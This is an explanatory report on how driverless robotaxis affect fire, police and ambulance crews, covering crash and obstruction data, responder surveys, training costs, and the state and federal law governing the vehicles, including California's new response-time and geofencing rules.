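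Waymo's September update extended the analysis to more than 270 million miles through June. The reduction in injury crashes was again 82 percent. The new figure for serious crashes was a 95 percent reduction, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

The company did this analysis itself, and the result depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. But unlike the obstruction logs, the analysis has a defined event, a known mileage and a comparison with human drivers. An error would have to be very large to turn an 82 percent reduction into an increase.

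The crash comparison and the fire department's reports can both be accurate because they measure different harms. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 18. Paramedics would have 82 fewer crashes to attend, a benefit that interference logs don't include. If one of those cars delays an ambulance and the patient gets worse, the crash comparison doesn't include that harm, because the car hit nobody. The cautious stopping that helps prevent collisions may also cause some of the obstruction.

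A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi should care about the rate of incidents per mile, but a fire chief has a fixed number of engines and has to care about the total. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the number per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. Similarly, if a company halves its rate of obstruction per mile but drives four times as far, crews meet twice as many stuck cars. Waymo's mileage is growing quickly enough for this to matter. Its two analyses imply that its cars drove roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, nearly a fifth of all the miles in the later analysis.

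Nobody seems to have comparable figures for human drivers, who also double-park, freeze at the sound of a siren and pull over to the wrong side. Crews seldom write a special report when this happens. San Francisco's own file includes two incidents that were recorded as problems with autonomous vehicles but also involved human drivers. In the first report, a garbage truck was already blocking the engine's lane. In March 2023, a ladder truck was stuck because Cruise cars had stopped on one side of Geary Street and people had double-parked on the other. The officer remarked that double parking was itself becoming a more common problem.

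It is quite possible that robotaxis obstruct responders less often per mile than human drivers do. They could instead do so more often, or less often but take longer to clear, since a human driver can usually respond to a shout. The existing logs don't show which is true.

A common measure would need one threshold for every vehicle, such as holding up an emergency vehicle for more than ten seconds. It would also need a count of how often emergency vehicles met each kind of car, including the times when nothing went wrong. A fire department could collect the data by sampling dashboard video from a few hundred emergency runs and noting each vehicle that failed to clear the way, whether a person or software was driving, and how long the delay lasted. The length of each delay would matter as much as the number of delays, because most are harmless and a few are not. A simple count would give the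 brief blockage after the Austin shooting the same weight as the 40-minute ambulance delay during the blackout.

Waymo may already have some of the data on this burden. Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week* attributes the figure in its title to a company spokesperson, who said it referred to California and that the cars responded appropriately in the overwhelming majority of cases. The website is a weak source, so the figure is useful only for showing what such a claim would leave unanswered. Either 99.9 or 99 percent could fairly be called an overwhelming majority, but the first would mean that 50 encounters a week went badly and the second 500.

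### What responders say when asked

Surveys can reach workers who never filled in a form. The largest survey covered here comes from a partnership between the Justice Department's community policing office, the International Association of Chiefs of Police and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. The researchers surveyed 378 members of police and other first responder agencies, ran focus groups, and then held 17 online sessions with specialists in areas such as crash investigation and police training (COPS Office, 2025).

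The published summary reports themes but no percentages. Responders wanted to recognize an automated vehicle at once, signal it to stop and be sure it would stay stopped. Focus group members doubted that a vehicle would recognize an officer standing in the road, and they wanted to know who would be at fault in a crash. One officer suggested that directing traffic might eventually require standard equipment and gestures that the vehicles could recognize. That would probably help, but police would have to be retrained to accommodate the vehicles.

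For *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (2025), Trefz, Ivie and their team at Texas A&M interviewed responders, companies and officials, analyzed state policies and compared the plans that companies write for emergency crews. The work ran from September 2023 to April 2025. In April 2024 the team brought these groups together at a summit, where Cruise and Waymo demonstrated their cars, and surveyed the participants as they left. The team found gaps in knowledge, operational difficulties and shortcomings in policy, and used the findings to write a guide that helps Texas responders recognize and deal with the vehicles.

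Neither study used a random sample of responders, and people who attend a summit on automated vehicles have probably thought about them more than most responders have. The findings can also go out of date quickly. Several companies started or stopped operating in Texas during the 20 months of the study there, and Trefz and colleagues advise readers to verify anything they cite from it. Both studies are good sources on what responders need to know, but they can't be used to estimate how many hours a typical crew loses.

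In another survey, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) gave an online questionnaire to 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. The staff imagined riding as crew in a driverless ambulance, first on an ordinary trip and then on an emergency run.

They were lukewarm about autonomous ambulances, rating the need for them at 3.3 on average on a seven-point scale and their usefulness for reducing workload at 4.5. For emergency runs, they expected less of a safety benefit, felt more anxious, trusted the vehicle less and were less willing to ride in it.

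When asked who would be most responsible for a crash on an ordinary trip, 21 of the 34 workers chose the crew on board, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For a crash on an emergency run, 19 chose the crew. The 18 who chose the crew both times assigned it about 85 percent of the responsibility on average, even though the crew would not be steering the vehicle. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the workers assign the blame to themselves.

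The sample is small and comes from a single station, and one of the two researchers works for the city's fire bureau. Everyone answered the questions about ordinary trips first, which may have led some people to repeat their answers. Only one respondent had used a highly automated driving service. The crew in this scenario also has a role in operating the vehicle, unlike a fire crew that finds a robotaxi in its way. Still, if even a few firefighters in American cities feel the same responsibility, they may hesitate before moving a stranger's car.

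### Hours and money

Nobody seems to have published a total for the time or money emergency services lose to driverless cars, and the available figures are piecemeal. In May 2023 a Cruise car drove over hoses outside a San Francisco fire station, and an official put the damage at several thousand dollars. During the 2025 blackout, the city's dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold, while 911 call volume was about 40 percent above average. One transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes behind a stuck car. Earlier, on a day in June 2025 without a blackout, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

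Some of the work never appears in a log of blocked streets. San Francisco's police told CNN they often have to help with stalled robotaxis. Waymo's staff have also asked for welfare checks on passengers who would not get out, and responders have sometimes found a drunk person asleep in the back seat. Waymo says it has cut emergency calls about passengers by more than half, but without the starting number, outsiders can't tell how many remain.

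Training may take more of emergency workers' time than the incidents do. By mid-2023 Waymo had trained more than 900 of San Francisco's police and firefighters. If each person trained for an hour, a figure assumed here for illustration, that took more than 900 hours. If each of the fire department's 55 incident reports represents a crew of four losing ten minutes, the incidents took about 37 hours. Even if crews reported only one incident in ten, the lost time would be about 370 hours, well below the training time.

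The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a department can schedule training for a quiet afternoon, while a car can block a fire engine at any time. But training recurs. Nicholson and colleagues complained that each company required separate instruction, with no industry standard, and that the content did not address the problems crews were having. Waymo has now trained more than 35,000 responders at over 150 agencies in person. Assuming one hour each, as before, that is 35,000 hours of public workers' time, about the same as 17 people working full time for a year.

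San Francisco may soon have to estimate part of this burden in dollars. Supervisor Connie Chan wants a "cost recovery fee" for cases in which an autonomous vehicle impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. The city could calculate the wages of a delayed crew fairly easily, and for a ten-minute delay they would be small. The harm to whoever was waiting for that crew is much harder to estimate. Nicholson told the state commission that a fire can double in size in one minute, so the same delay might make no difference on one call but lead to the loss of a home on another.

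## Which legal powers do cities and emergency services hold?

A city that wants to bill a robotaxi company for delaying a fire crew needs the legal authority to do so as well as an estimate of the cost. Many American cities have no powers specific to driverless cars, so their officials use older powers over streets, curbs and buildings, and try to persuade state agencies to act where those powers fall short.

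### The car and the driver

American governments have traditionally regulated cars and drivers separately. NHTSA, a federal agency, regulates the vehicle and can order recalls, while states license drivers, register cars and write most traffic law, and cities manage their own streets. In a robotaxi, the driving software is part of the vehicle but also does the driver's job, so both the federal government and the states have a claim to regulate it.

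Federal decisions mostly concern what a company may build, but they can also affect what local police can do. In July 2026 NHTSA cleared Zoox, an Amazon company, to deploy up to 2,500 of its robotaxis a year for two years, according to Fischer's *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026). These robotaxis have no steering wheel, so police could not drive one out of an ambulance's way, as the officer in Austin did with a Waymo.

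### How preemption works

A 2017 Texas law, Senate Bill 2205, preempts any city regulation related to the operation of automated vehicles. It also barred state agencies from imposing such rules. A company could run driverless cars if they were registered, insured, fitted with a data recorder, compliant with federal standards and able to follow traffic law. Until a 2025 law created a state authorization, no Texas official could block a company by withholding a permit. Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times.

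This kind of preemption covers rules about automated vehicles. Cities can still enforce rules that apply to every vehicle, such as no-parking zones, and most of their remaining power comes from those general rules.

California requires permits for driverless cars, and two state agencies issue them. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may put driverless cars on public roads, and where. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousines and ride-hailing, decides whether the company may carry passengers. A city can file a protest with the commission but has no veto.

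Protests have rarely changed the outcome. Waymo applied in January 2024 to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula, and CPUC staff approved the request six weeks later (CPUC, 2024). The commission then reaffirmed the approval over the protests of local officials (TechSpot). Staff took six and a half months to review Waymo's next large expansion, to more of Northern and Southern California, but also approved it (CPUC, 2026). *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transportation officials were calling for more control over the cars in November 2026, after California banned Waymo from freeways and an incident occurred at a San Diego trolley station.

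In *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), the National Association of City Transportation Officials, a group of city transport departments, classes Texas and Florida as fully preempted and California as state-led. It expects Washington State and Illinois to create systems that give local governments some authority. Washington, D.C., has no state above it, so its council can hold up driverless service by not acting. A bill to allow deployment stalled in a council committee in November 2026 amid arguments over jobs and public safety, as Collins (2026) reported in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*.

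### San Francisco against the state

In December 2022 Waymo asked the CPUC for permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. In an early filing, SFMTA said the city's transport agencies did "not oppose" commercial service, but they objected to the scope of the request. The following May, SFMTA (2023) complained that it covered more than 95 percent of the city's road miles, at all hours and with no limit on the number of cars. City officials wanted the state to expand the service in steps, each depending on how the cars had performed, and to collect more data along the way.

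The commission's draft decision acknowledged that unplanned stops could endanger people and block transit, but it recommended approval without conditions. At the commission's special meeting about emergency crews on August 7, 2023, Waymo disclosed 58 cases in which staff had to retrieve a car, with an average response time of 10 minutes. Darius Luttropp, a deputy fire chief, said most firefighters don't carry phones on emergency calls, so asking them to phone the company made little sense.

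Three days later the commissioners voted 3–1 in favor of both Waymo and Cruise. Both companies could already offer free driverless rides in the city around the clock, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), so the vote changed less on the street than the dispute might suggest. But fares gave them a reason to expand, and the commission had set no limit on how much they could.

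The three commissioners in the majority reasoned that the companies had met the existing rules, which came from a 2020 decision that required a passenger safety plan but set no threshold for past performance. One of the three, Darcie Houck, asked staff to report within three months on options for capping the fleets or suspending the programs. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted no, said it was "short-sighted" to find that the companies had a good safety record, and wanted an explanation of why the incidents kept happening.

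San Francisco (2023) applied in September for a rehearing of the Waymo decision and filed a similar application about Cruise. The city argued that the commission had used a simplified procedure, the "advice letter", which the commission's rules reserve for requests unlikely to be controversial. This procedure includes no evidentiary hearing, so the commission had never formally weighed what firefighters told it on August 7. The city also argued that the commission had neglected its legal duty to protect the public as well as passengers, and that it should have carried out an environmental review.

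In October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo kept operating, and in December the city attorney asked a state appeals court to revoke its permit, according to The Robot Report.

San Francisco lost its case against the commission in January 2025. The judges would overturn the commission only if "no reasonable person" could have reached its conclusions, as Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains. They found it reasonable for the commission to concentrate on passengers and leave road safety to the DMV, which knew far more about it. They also noted that nobody had challenged the 2020 decision. The city had warned about possible problems at the time, but driverless cars had hardly begun to cause any, and the commission settled the criteria before the city had evidence.

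Weak data also hurt the city's case. The city had told the court that driverless cars crashed more often than average human drivers, but the judges rejected the figure because the city had extrapolated it from limited data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025). They accepted that the record showed few incidents, most of them minor. The judges were deciding whether the commission had acted reasonably on the evidence it had, so the ruling does not settle how often the cars obstruct fire crews.

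The commission has since begun a formal rulemaking on driverless passenger service, which is closer to what the city wanted in 2023. In January 2026 a judge in that proceeding asked how stopped cars had affected police and fire crews during the December blackout, and SFMTA (2026) submitted the city's records. The city can now argue about the criteria themselves, although the commission still decides.

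### Old powers put to new use

Without a say over permits, officials rely on their ordinary powers. The table gives an example of each power and its main limit.

| Power | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Directing traffic | After a 2023 explosion in San Francisco, an officer shouted at a Waymo and lit a flare in front of it | The software has to recognize the order |
| Towing | Some of the Waymos stuck after San Francisco's July 4 fireworks in 2026 needed a tow | A tow truck may be stuck in the same traffic |
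| Parking tickets | San Francisco gave Waymo's cars 589 in 2024, with fines of about $65,000 | The cost is small for a large company |
| Land-use and curb rules | Santa Monica ordered Waymo in late 2025 to stop overnight work at two charging lots after neighbors complained | The company can sue, and Waymo did |
| Airport access | San Francisco's airport gave Waymo a permit in 2025 that began with a human specialist at the wheel | It covers only airport property |
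| Closing streets for events and emergencies | San Francisco sends out "avoid the area" alerts | Waymo would not commit in March 2026 to connecting its software to them |
| Data-sharing agreements | SFMTA proposed reviewing the blackout stops jointly with the companies | A company can refuse unless a permit requires it |

These powers are strongest where the city owns something the company needs. San Francisco owns its airport, and officials got a gradual rollout there after failing to get one from the state for the streets. Parking tickets give officials far less influence, because a company could easily treat the 2024 fines, about $110 each, as a cost of doing business.

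Tickets for moving violations, such as running a red light, long failed against driverless cars in California because they traditionally went to the driver, whereas parking tickets go to the car's registered owner. For a moving violation, the officer wrote down the driver's name and license number, and the driver signed a promise to appear in court. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They let it go because there was nobody to cite.

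Texas avoided this problem with a 2017 law that treats the owner of the driving system as the car's operator under traffic law, even when nobody is inside. California officers have been able to issue a notice to the company since July 2026. Before that, the lack of tickets probably weakened the city's control of its streets and its case before the state. The CPUC denies or revokes a carrier's permit only for "repeated or egregious violations" of the vehicle code, and repeated violations are hard to prove when police cannot cite them.

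### NACTO's advice to cities

Most of NACTO's advice is about getting organized, which reflects how little formal authority cities have. It recommends that each city name one person to deal with all the companies and set up a working group that includes police and firefighters. It also suggests giving event organizers instructions for marking street closures so the cars can process them. It says cities should ask every company for a map of its service area, the number of cars on the street, the miles they drive with and without passengers, incident reports, and the start and end points of trips.

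NACTO expects companies to refuse to share much of this data unless a permit requires it. In that case, it suggests that cities collect their own data from 311 calls, street video and police records. Cities can also use their control over land. Companies with electric cars need charging sites, and NACTO advises cities to use the approval of those sites to obtain data. This could work well in a state like California, but a Texas city that required trip records before approving a charging depot might face a claim that it was regulating the cars indirectly.

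The guide recommends that cities study what the cars cost them, including responders' time on training and incidents, and charge fees to cover it. It warns that training will become unmanageable as more companies arrive, each with its own procedures. It suggests that pushing with a large vehicle may be the best way to clear a car that has no steering wheel and will not move in an emergency.

According to NACTO, fire and police leaders can often make a more compelling case to a state than transport officials can. San Francisco's experience suggests that their testimony is not enough by itself. The city's fire chief testified in detail in August 2023, and the commissioners approved the expansion three days later.

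### The case for uniform rules

Supporters of state or national rules argue that companies cannot build one product for dozens of sets of rules. In a July 2026 letter quoted by Fischer, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a pilot program that could override state law "to avoid a patchwork". Congressman Vince Fong has made a similar argument about driverless trucks, which routinely cross state lines (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, 2026). City rules could split the market further. A ride from downtown San Francisco to its airport passes through other cities, and it would be impractical for a car to change its emergency procedures at each boundary.

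This argument is convincing for sensors, software and how a car responds to a siren. It is weaker for streets and curbs, since taxi and delivery companies already deal with local parking rules, school zones and parade routes. Cities could also agree on a common format for closing streets to driverless cars, and each could still decide when to close its own.

Another concern is that a group with a strong interest in keeping the cars out, such as taxi drivers who could lose their jobs, may capture a city council more easily than a distant agency. Supporters of national rules might see the debate over jobs in Washington, D.C., as an example, though a legislature is entitled to consider jobs. State and federal agencies can also be captured by the companies they regulate.

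Delay may also lead to deaths and injuries. Suppose human drivers would cause 40 injury crashes over the distance a robotaxi fleet would cover in one city in a year. If robotaxis had 82 percent fewer, as in Waymo's own analysis, keeping them out for that year would mean about 33 more injury crashes. The benefit would be smaller if many passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. This is a good reason not to ban the cars, but a weaker reason to oppose conditions that would let them operate while the company fixed particular problems, as San Francisco had requested.

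A federal rule can be as strict as a local one. For example, a national standard could require every car to keep out of fire scenes. Opponents of federal preemption mainly fear that Congress will remove local powers without putting much in their place. Brooks (2026) testified for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, and objected that a draft federal bill eliminated accountability to state and local governments while omitting vital safety protections.

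### What Congress could change

That draft became the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), which would require a manufacturer to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument with evidence that its driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer would have to explain how the system responds to emergency vehicles, emergency personnel and school buses, and how it obeys local traffic law. The federal government could obtain the safety case on request, but a fire department would have no right to see it.

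Under the bill, no state or city could prohibit, "in whole or in part", the sale or introduction of a vehicle with a safety case. They would keep their traffic laws, vehicle registration, inspections, insurance rules and congestion management. Texas cities would lose few powers that the state has not already taken from them. California could lose more if courts regarded its operating permits as a partial ban. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) describes the bill as preempting state laws on autonomous vehicles, but the bill's wording is about making and selling vehicles, so it is arguable whether it would also preempt rules on operating them.

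The bill would also stop states and cities from requiring manufacturers to report serious crashes to them directly. They would instead get the information from a national database, subject to confidentiality rules. Like the current federal reports, the database would omit incidents in which a car blocks a fire engine without hitting anything, so the bill would apparently still allow a state to demand reports of them.

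A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, one of its two sponsors, withdrew her support and voted no, although she expected the two parties to agree eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The full committee had still not reached a consensus by June (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). The committee's leaders hoped to add the bill to a larger highway funding law. Congress has extended the current highway law only until December 11, 2026 (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026), so whether the bill would be added was still undecided in early December.

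Rules for driverless trucks have more support. In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62–2 for a highway bill that includes such rules. The bill would apply existing federal preemption of state truck-safety laws to driverless trucks and require the trucks' remote staff to work in the United States.

Another pending bill, Congressman Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would give emergency services more power. It would require companies to run a 24-hour hotline that answers within 30 seconds. It would also create geofencing directives, which are official instructions to a company to keep its cars out of a marked area. Companies would have two minutes to comply, and a directive could last up to 72 hours. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief support the bill.

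### Britain, Germany and Japan

In Britain, some local bodies can veto certain driverless passenger services. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, national ministers grant the permits, but a service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. Ministers must also consult the emergency services and road authorities that a service is likely to affect substantially.

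Under Germany's 2021 law, a federal agency approves a driverless vehicle, and an authority in each state approves the area where it may operate. Every driverless vehicle also needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch it off or approve a maneuver. If the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take any steps needed for road safety. Police therefore have someone with a legal duty to act, but the supervisor remains in control of the car.

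Since April 2023, a company in Japan has needed a permit to operate autonomous vehicles from the prefecture's public safety commission, which supervises the local police. Before granting a permit, the commission must ask the mayor of each town on the route for an opinion, but it does not have to follow it. The commission can suspend or revoke the permit if the company breaks the rules.

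## How have complaints from the street become binding rules?

American cities can rarely restrict a driverless fleet themselves, so a fire chief or school district with a complaint usually has to persuade a state or federal agency to act. Between 2023 and late 2026, regulators acted after complaints about Cruise in San Francisco and about driverless cars near school buses in Austin, at emergency scenes in both cities, and in freeway construction zones in California.

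A complaint can come before a rule without causing it. One way to check is to look at what changed just before the agency acted, and whether the agency left alone another company that had drawn similar complaints. Another is to compare the rule with the complaint. If fire crews complain about unanswered hotlines and lawmakers then regulate hotlines, the crews probably had some influence.

### Cruise and the fire department

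San Francisco's fire crews filed their first report in April 2022, and for the next 16 months the California DMV let both Cruise and Waymo keep their permits. On August 17, 2023, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck on its way to an emergency. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet during an investigation, and the company agreed.

A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a crash on October 2. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. The marked-up regulations in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* show that both findings were already grounds for immediate suspension. General Motors later stopped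 funding Cruise, CBS News reported.

The fire department's reports alone can't explain the suspension. Crews had complained about both companies, but the DMV restricted only Cruise. That autumn Cruise, unlike the other company, was involved in a collision that left a pedestrian badly injured and in a dispute over whether it had been honest with its regulator. The fire chief had been warning about the cars for months, so the reports may have made the DMV quicker to act in August, but the DMV still waited for a collision.

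The crews' influence is easier to see in Assembly Bill 1777, by Assemblymember Phil Ting, which became law in September 2024. It requires companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and to give police and firefighters access to a car's manual controls. In 2023, a battalion chief had knocked on a Waymo's window and nobody had answered, and Waymo had refused to let a firefighter drive one of its cars off a narrow street. The dragging involved neither problem, so the match between the crews' reports and the law is fairly good evidence that they helped shape it. The new duties did not take effect until July 1, 2026, almost three years after fire officials testified to the state.

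### School buses in Austin

A car that passes a stopped school bus is much easier to count than one that gets in a fire crew's way. The bus's stop sign is either out or not, the same law applies to every driver, and cameras on Austin's buses film passing cars. The school district therefore had better evidence than San Francisco's firefighters, who had to decide for themselves which delays were worth reporting.

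NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. In November, the Austin school district told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those incidents came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. NHTSA asked Waymo about the Austin incidents in early December, and the company issued a recall that month. In a software recall like this one, the company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and updates the cars remotely.

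Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* gives totals of at least 20 in Austin and six in Atlanta by January 2026. The website is wrong about some details of the new rules, but its Austin figure is close to the district's.

The Atlanta video came first, but Austin's count probably did more to cause the recall. Without the count, Waymo could have told NHTSA that the November update had solved the problem. It didn't take a death to make NHTSA act, so this is the clearest of the four cases in which a record kept by outsiders made a difference.

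A recall, however, is narrower than a rule because it obliges one company to repair one defect. The district had asked for the cars to be kept off the road at pick-up and drop-off times, but no agency ordered this. Waymo's cars continued to pass buses after the recall.

### The March meeting and the July letter

In March 2026, emergency officials from San Francisco and Austin met privately with NHTSA. According to a WIRED article summarized by Jalopnik, the officials said Waymo was "backsliding": its cars had improved for a time and then got worse, and the company's responses during actual emergencies had deteriorated too.

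On July 8, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars that the cars' inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes was a "functional insufficiency" (NHTSA, 2026). Safety engineers use this term when a system works as intended but its design isn't good enough for the situation. Koopman and Widen had criticized older safety standards for not covering such cases. Morrison also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are "edge cases", situations so rare that a designer might be excused for not handling them.

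The letter was strongly worded but created no new duty. It told companies to make the problem a priority and to present their solutions in meetings by the end of July, but it set no test for the cars to pass. Morrison pointed out that human drivers who impede emergency crews can face fines or jail, but Axios noted it was unclear how NHTSA would punish a company for the same thing.

The letter could still lead to binding rules. In the accompanying press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA announced that it had started work on national performance standards for driverless vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. The release also praised the agency for removing red tape, so companies could reasonably have been unsure how much pressure to expect.

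The March meeting plausibly helped produce the letter. Describing the trend as "recent" makes more sense if NHTSA had heard officials describe an improvement followed by a decline. But the letter mentions neither the meeting nor the cities. Other events could also explain it, such as the Austin shooting on March 1 or the June 20 incident in which an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene.

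If the meeting did matter, it was probably because of who attended. Fire and police departments deal with the cars in several cities and have no product to sell, so a federal agency may take their general impression seriously, even though the letter gives no count like the one Austin's school district had supplied.

The companies' answers are mostly unknown. Waymo declined to comment to Axios, and its spokesperson's figure for weekly encounters with emergency vehicles covered only existing performance. According to Live in the Future, Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles on July 17 because they could not detect heavy smoke, but the June fire might have led to that recall without any letter. Neither NHTSA nor the companies seem to have published what they discussed at the meetings planned for late July.

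### The freeway bar

Waymo's trouble on freeways began in Phoenix on April 11 and 19, 2026, when its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones six times. According to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, an internal safety committee began reviewing the cases on April 20 and restricted freeway driving. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zones or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

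On May 19 a passenger in the San Francisco Bay Area, Elliot Slade, posted a video. He wrote that his Waymo had "blasted through cones" at highway speed and driven away from the police, SFist (2026) reported. Waymo then suspended freeway rides. It also recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

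The cars later returned to the freeways, and the problem came back. In November the California DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from every freeway in the state (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, November 17, 2026). Waymo referred to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Several cars had entered a closed construction area, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. It stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

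The phrase "imminent hazard" comes from regulations that the DMV had adopted in April. The regulations let the department immediately limit a company's fleet size, hours, area or type of road, or require a human in the car. In 2023 the DMV had asked Cruise to shrink its fleet, and by 2026 it could order Waymo off one type of road without suspending the whole service. These narrower powers probably make the DMV more likely to act, since a regulator with only drastic options may hesitate to use them.

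A company can request a hearing within five days of such an order, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company sends the DMV data on how it has fixed the problem. The regulations give road crews and police no formal part in that decision.

Complaints from people who neither run nor ride in the cars seem to have mattered less here than in the other cases. Waymo reviewed the Phoenix incidents itself, and the best-known complaint came from a paying passenger. The DMV acted after a failure recurred despite a recall, this time in front of the state highway patrol. It acted without waiting for a death or an injury, and a car at freeway speed could easily have killed a road worker. Firefighters had complained for years about blocked engines on city streets without getting a comparable order against Waymo. The harm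 from a blocked engine is harder to foresee and to blame on the car.

### What California now requires

Most of California's new duties come from AB 1777 and the regulations the DMV adopted to carry it out. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their approval on April 28, 2026. The first draft had gone out for comment on April 25, 2025, according to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, so the December 2025 blackout and the March 2026 meeting can't have prompted the proposal, although the department was still revising the text when the blackout happened.

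The table also includes a separate law on fines from October 2026.

| What the company must do | Who can set it off | Time allowed | What can follow if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency phone line or the car's intercom | Dispatchers, police and other first responders | 30 seconds | The DMV may not renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area | Dispatchers, police and other first responders | 2 minutes | Restriction or suspension of the permit |
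| Send the DMV a notice of noncompliance | A police officer who sees a traffic violation | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent | Restriction or suspension of the permit |
| Report stalled vehicles | Nobody, since the reports are routine | Every quarter | Restriction or suspension of the permit |
| Clear a car that is blocking first responders | The blockage itself | 30 minutes | A fine of up to $10,000 |

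A person, not a recording, must answer. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*, requires that person to have "situational awareness" of all the company's driverless cars on public roads. Nobody could follow more than 3,000 cars at once in any ordinary sense, and the DMV's version requires awareness only of the vehicle in question.

The person who answers must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, "or" make it move as the official directs. A company could argue that the "or" makes any one of these enough. An employee who can only immobilize the car might then satisfy the law, even when the car has already stopped in front of a fire engine. This matters more for a Zoox, which has no steering wheel, than for cars with manual controls, because another clause gives police and firefighters access to those controls.

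A notice of noncompliance looks like a traffic ticket but carries no fine. A police officer records the alleged violation, the time, the place and the license plate, and confirms that the car was driving itself. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the form with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company employee at the scene. The company forwards it to the DMV, which can ask for sensor data and video. Firefighters can order cars out of an area but ordinarily can't write a notice, so a fire crew that sees a violation has to find a police officer who saw it too.

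CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have had police cite the manufacturer directly. The final law relies on record-keeping instead. Ting argued in Land Line, a trucking magazine, that with enough data the DMV could track safety better and adjust permits. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, so recording violations may work just as well, as long as the records lead to action.

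### One directive, from dispatcher to car

The two-minute duty does not mean that the cars will be gone in two minutes, though it is easy to misread that way. The following example, with invented times and places, shows what it covers.

Before any emergency, the city has to tell each company that it wants to send geofencing directives, and the company then has 30 business days to explain how. Suppose a city has done this and a gas main breaks at 6 p.m. The fire captain radios a dispatcher, who writes a message naming the intersection, the surrounding blocks and a duration of two hours. Under the law, the message can identify the area by address, intersection or coordinates, and the dispatcher can send it by any commonly available means. If three companies operate in the city, the dispatcher has to reach all three.

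One company receives the message at 6:03 and must direct its fleet by 6:05. Cars outside the area then plan routes around it. A car 800 feet inside the boundary gets the same instruction. It would need about 36 seconds to leave at 15 miles per hour, or eight minutes in a queue moving 100 feet a minute, and in a complete jam it could not leave. The company would have met its two-minute duty to direct the fleet in all three cases.

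Leaving is the wrong response for some cars. If a car has stopped on a fire hose, the crew may want it to stay there until they have shut off the water. Someone then has to phone the company or use the intercom, so the 30-second duty is still needed even when the directive works perfectly.

The order lapses at 8 p.m. unless an official extends it. A 2024 draft would instead have required the official to tell the company when the emergency was over, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final version is easier on a busy dispatcher, but the cars may return too early if nobody remembers to extend it.

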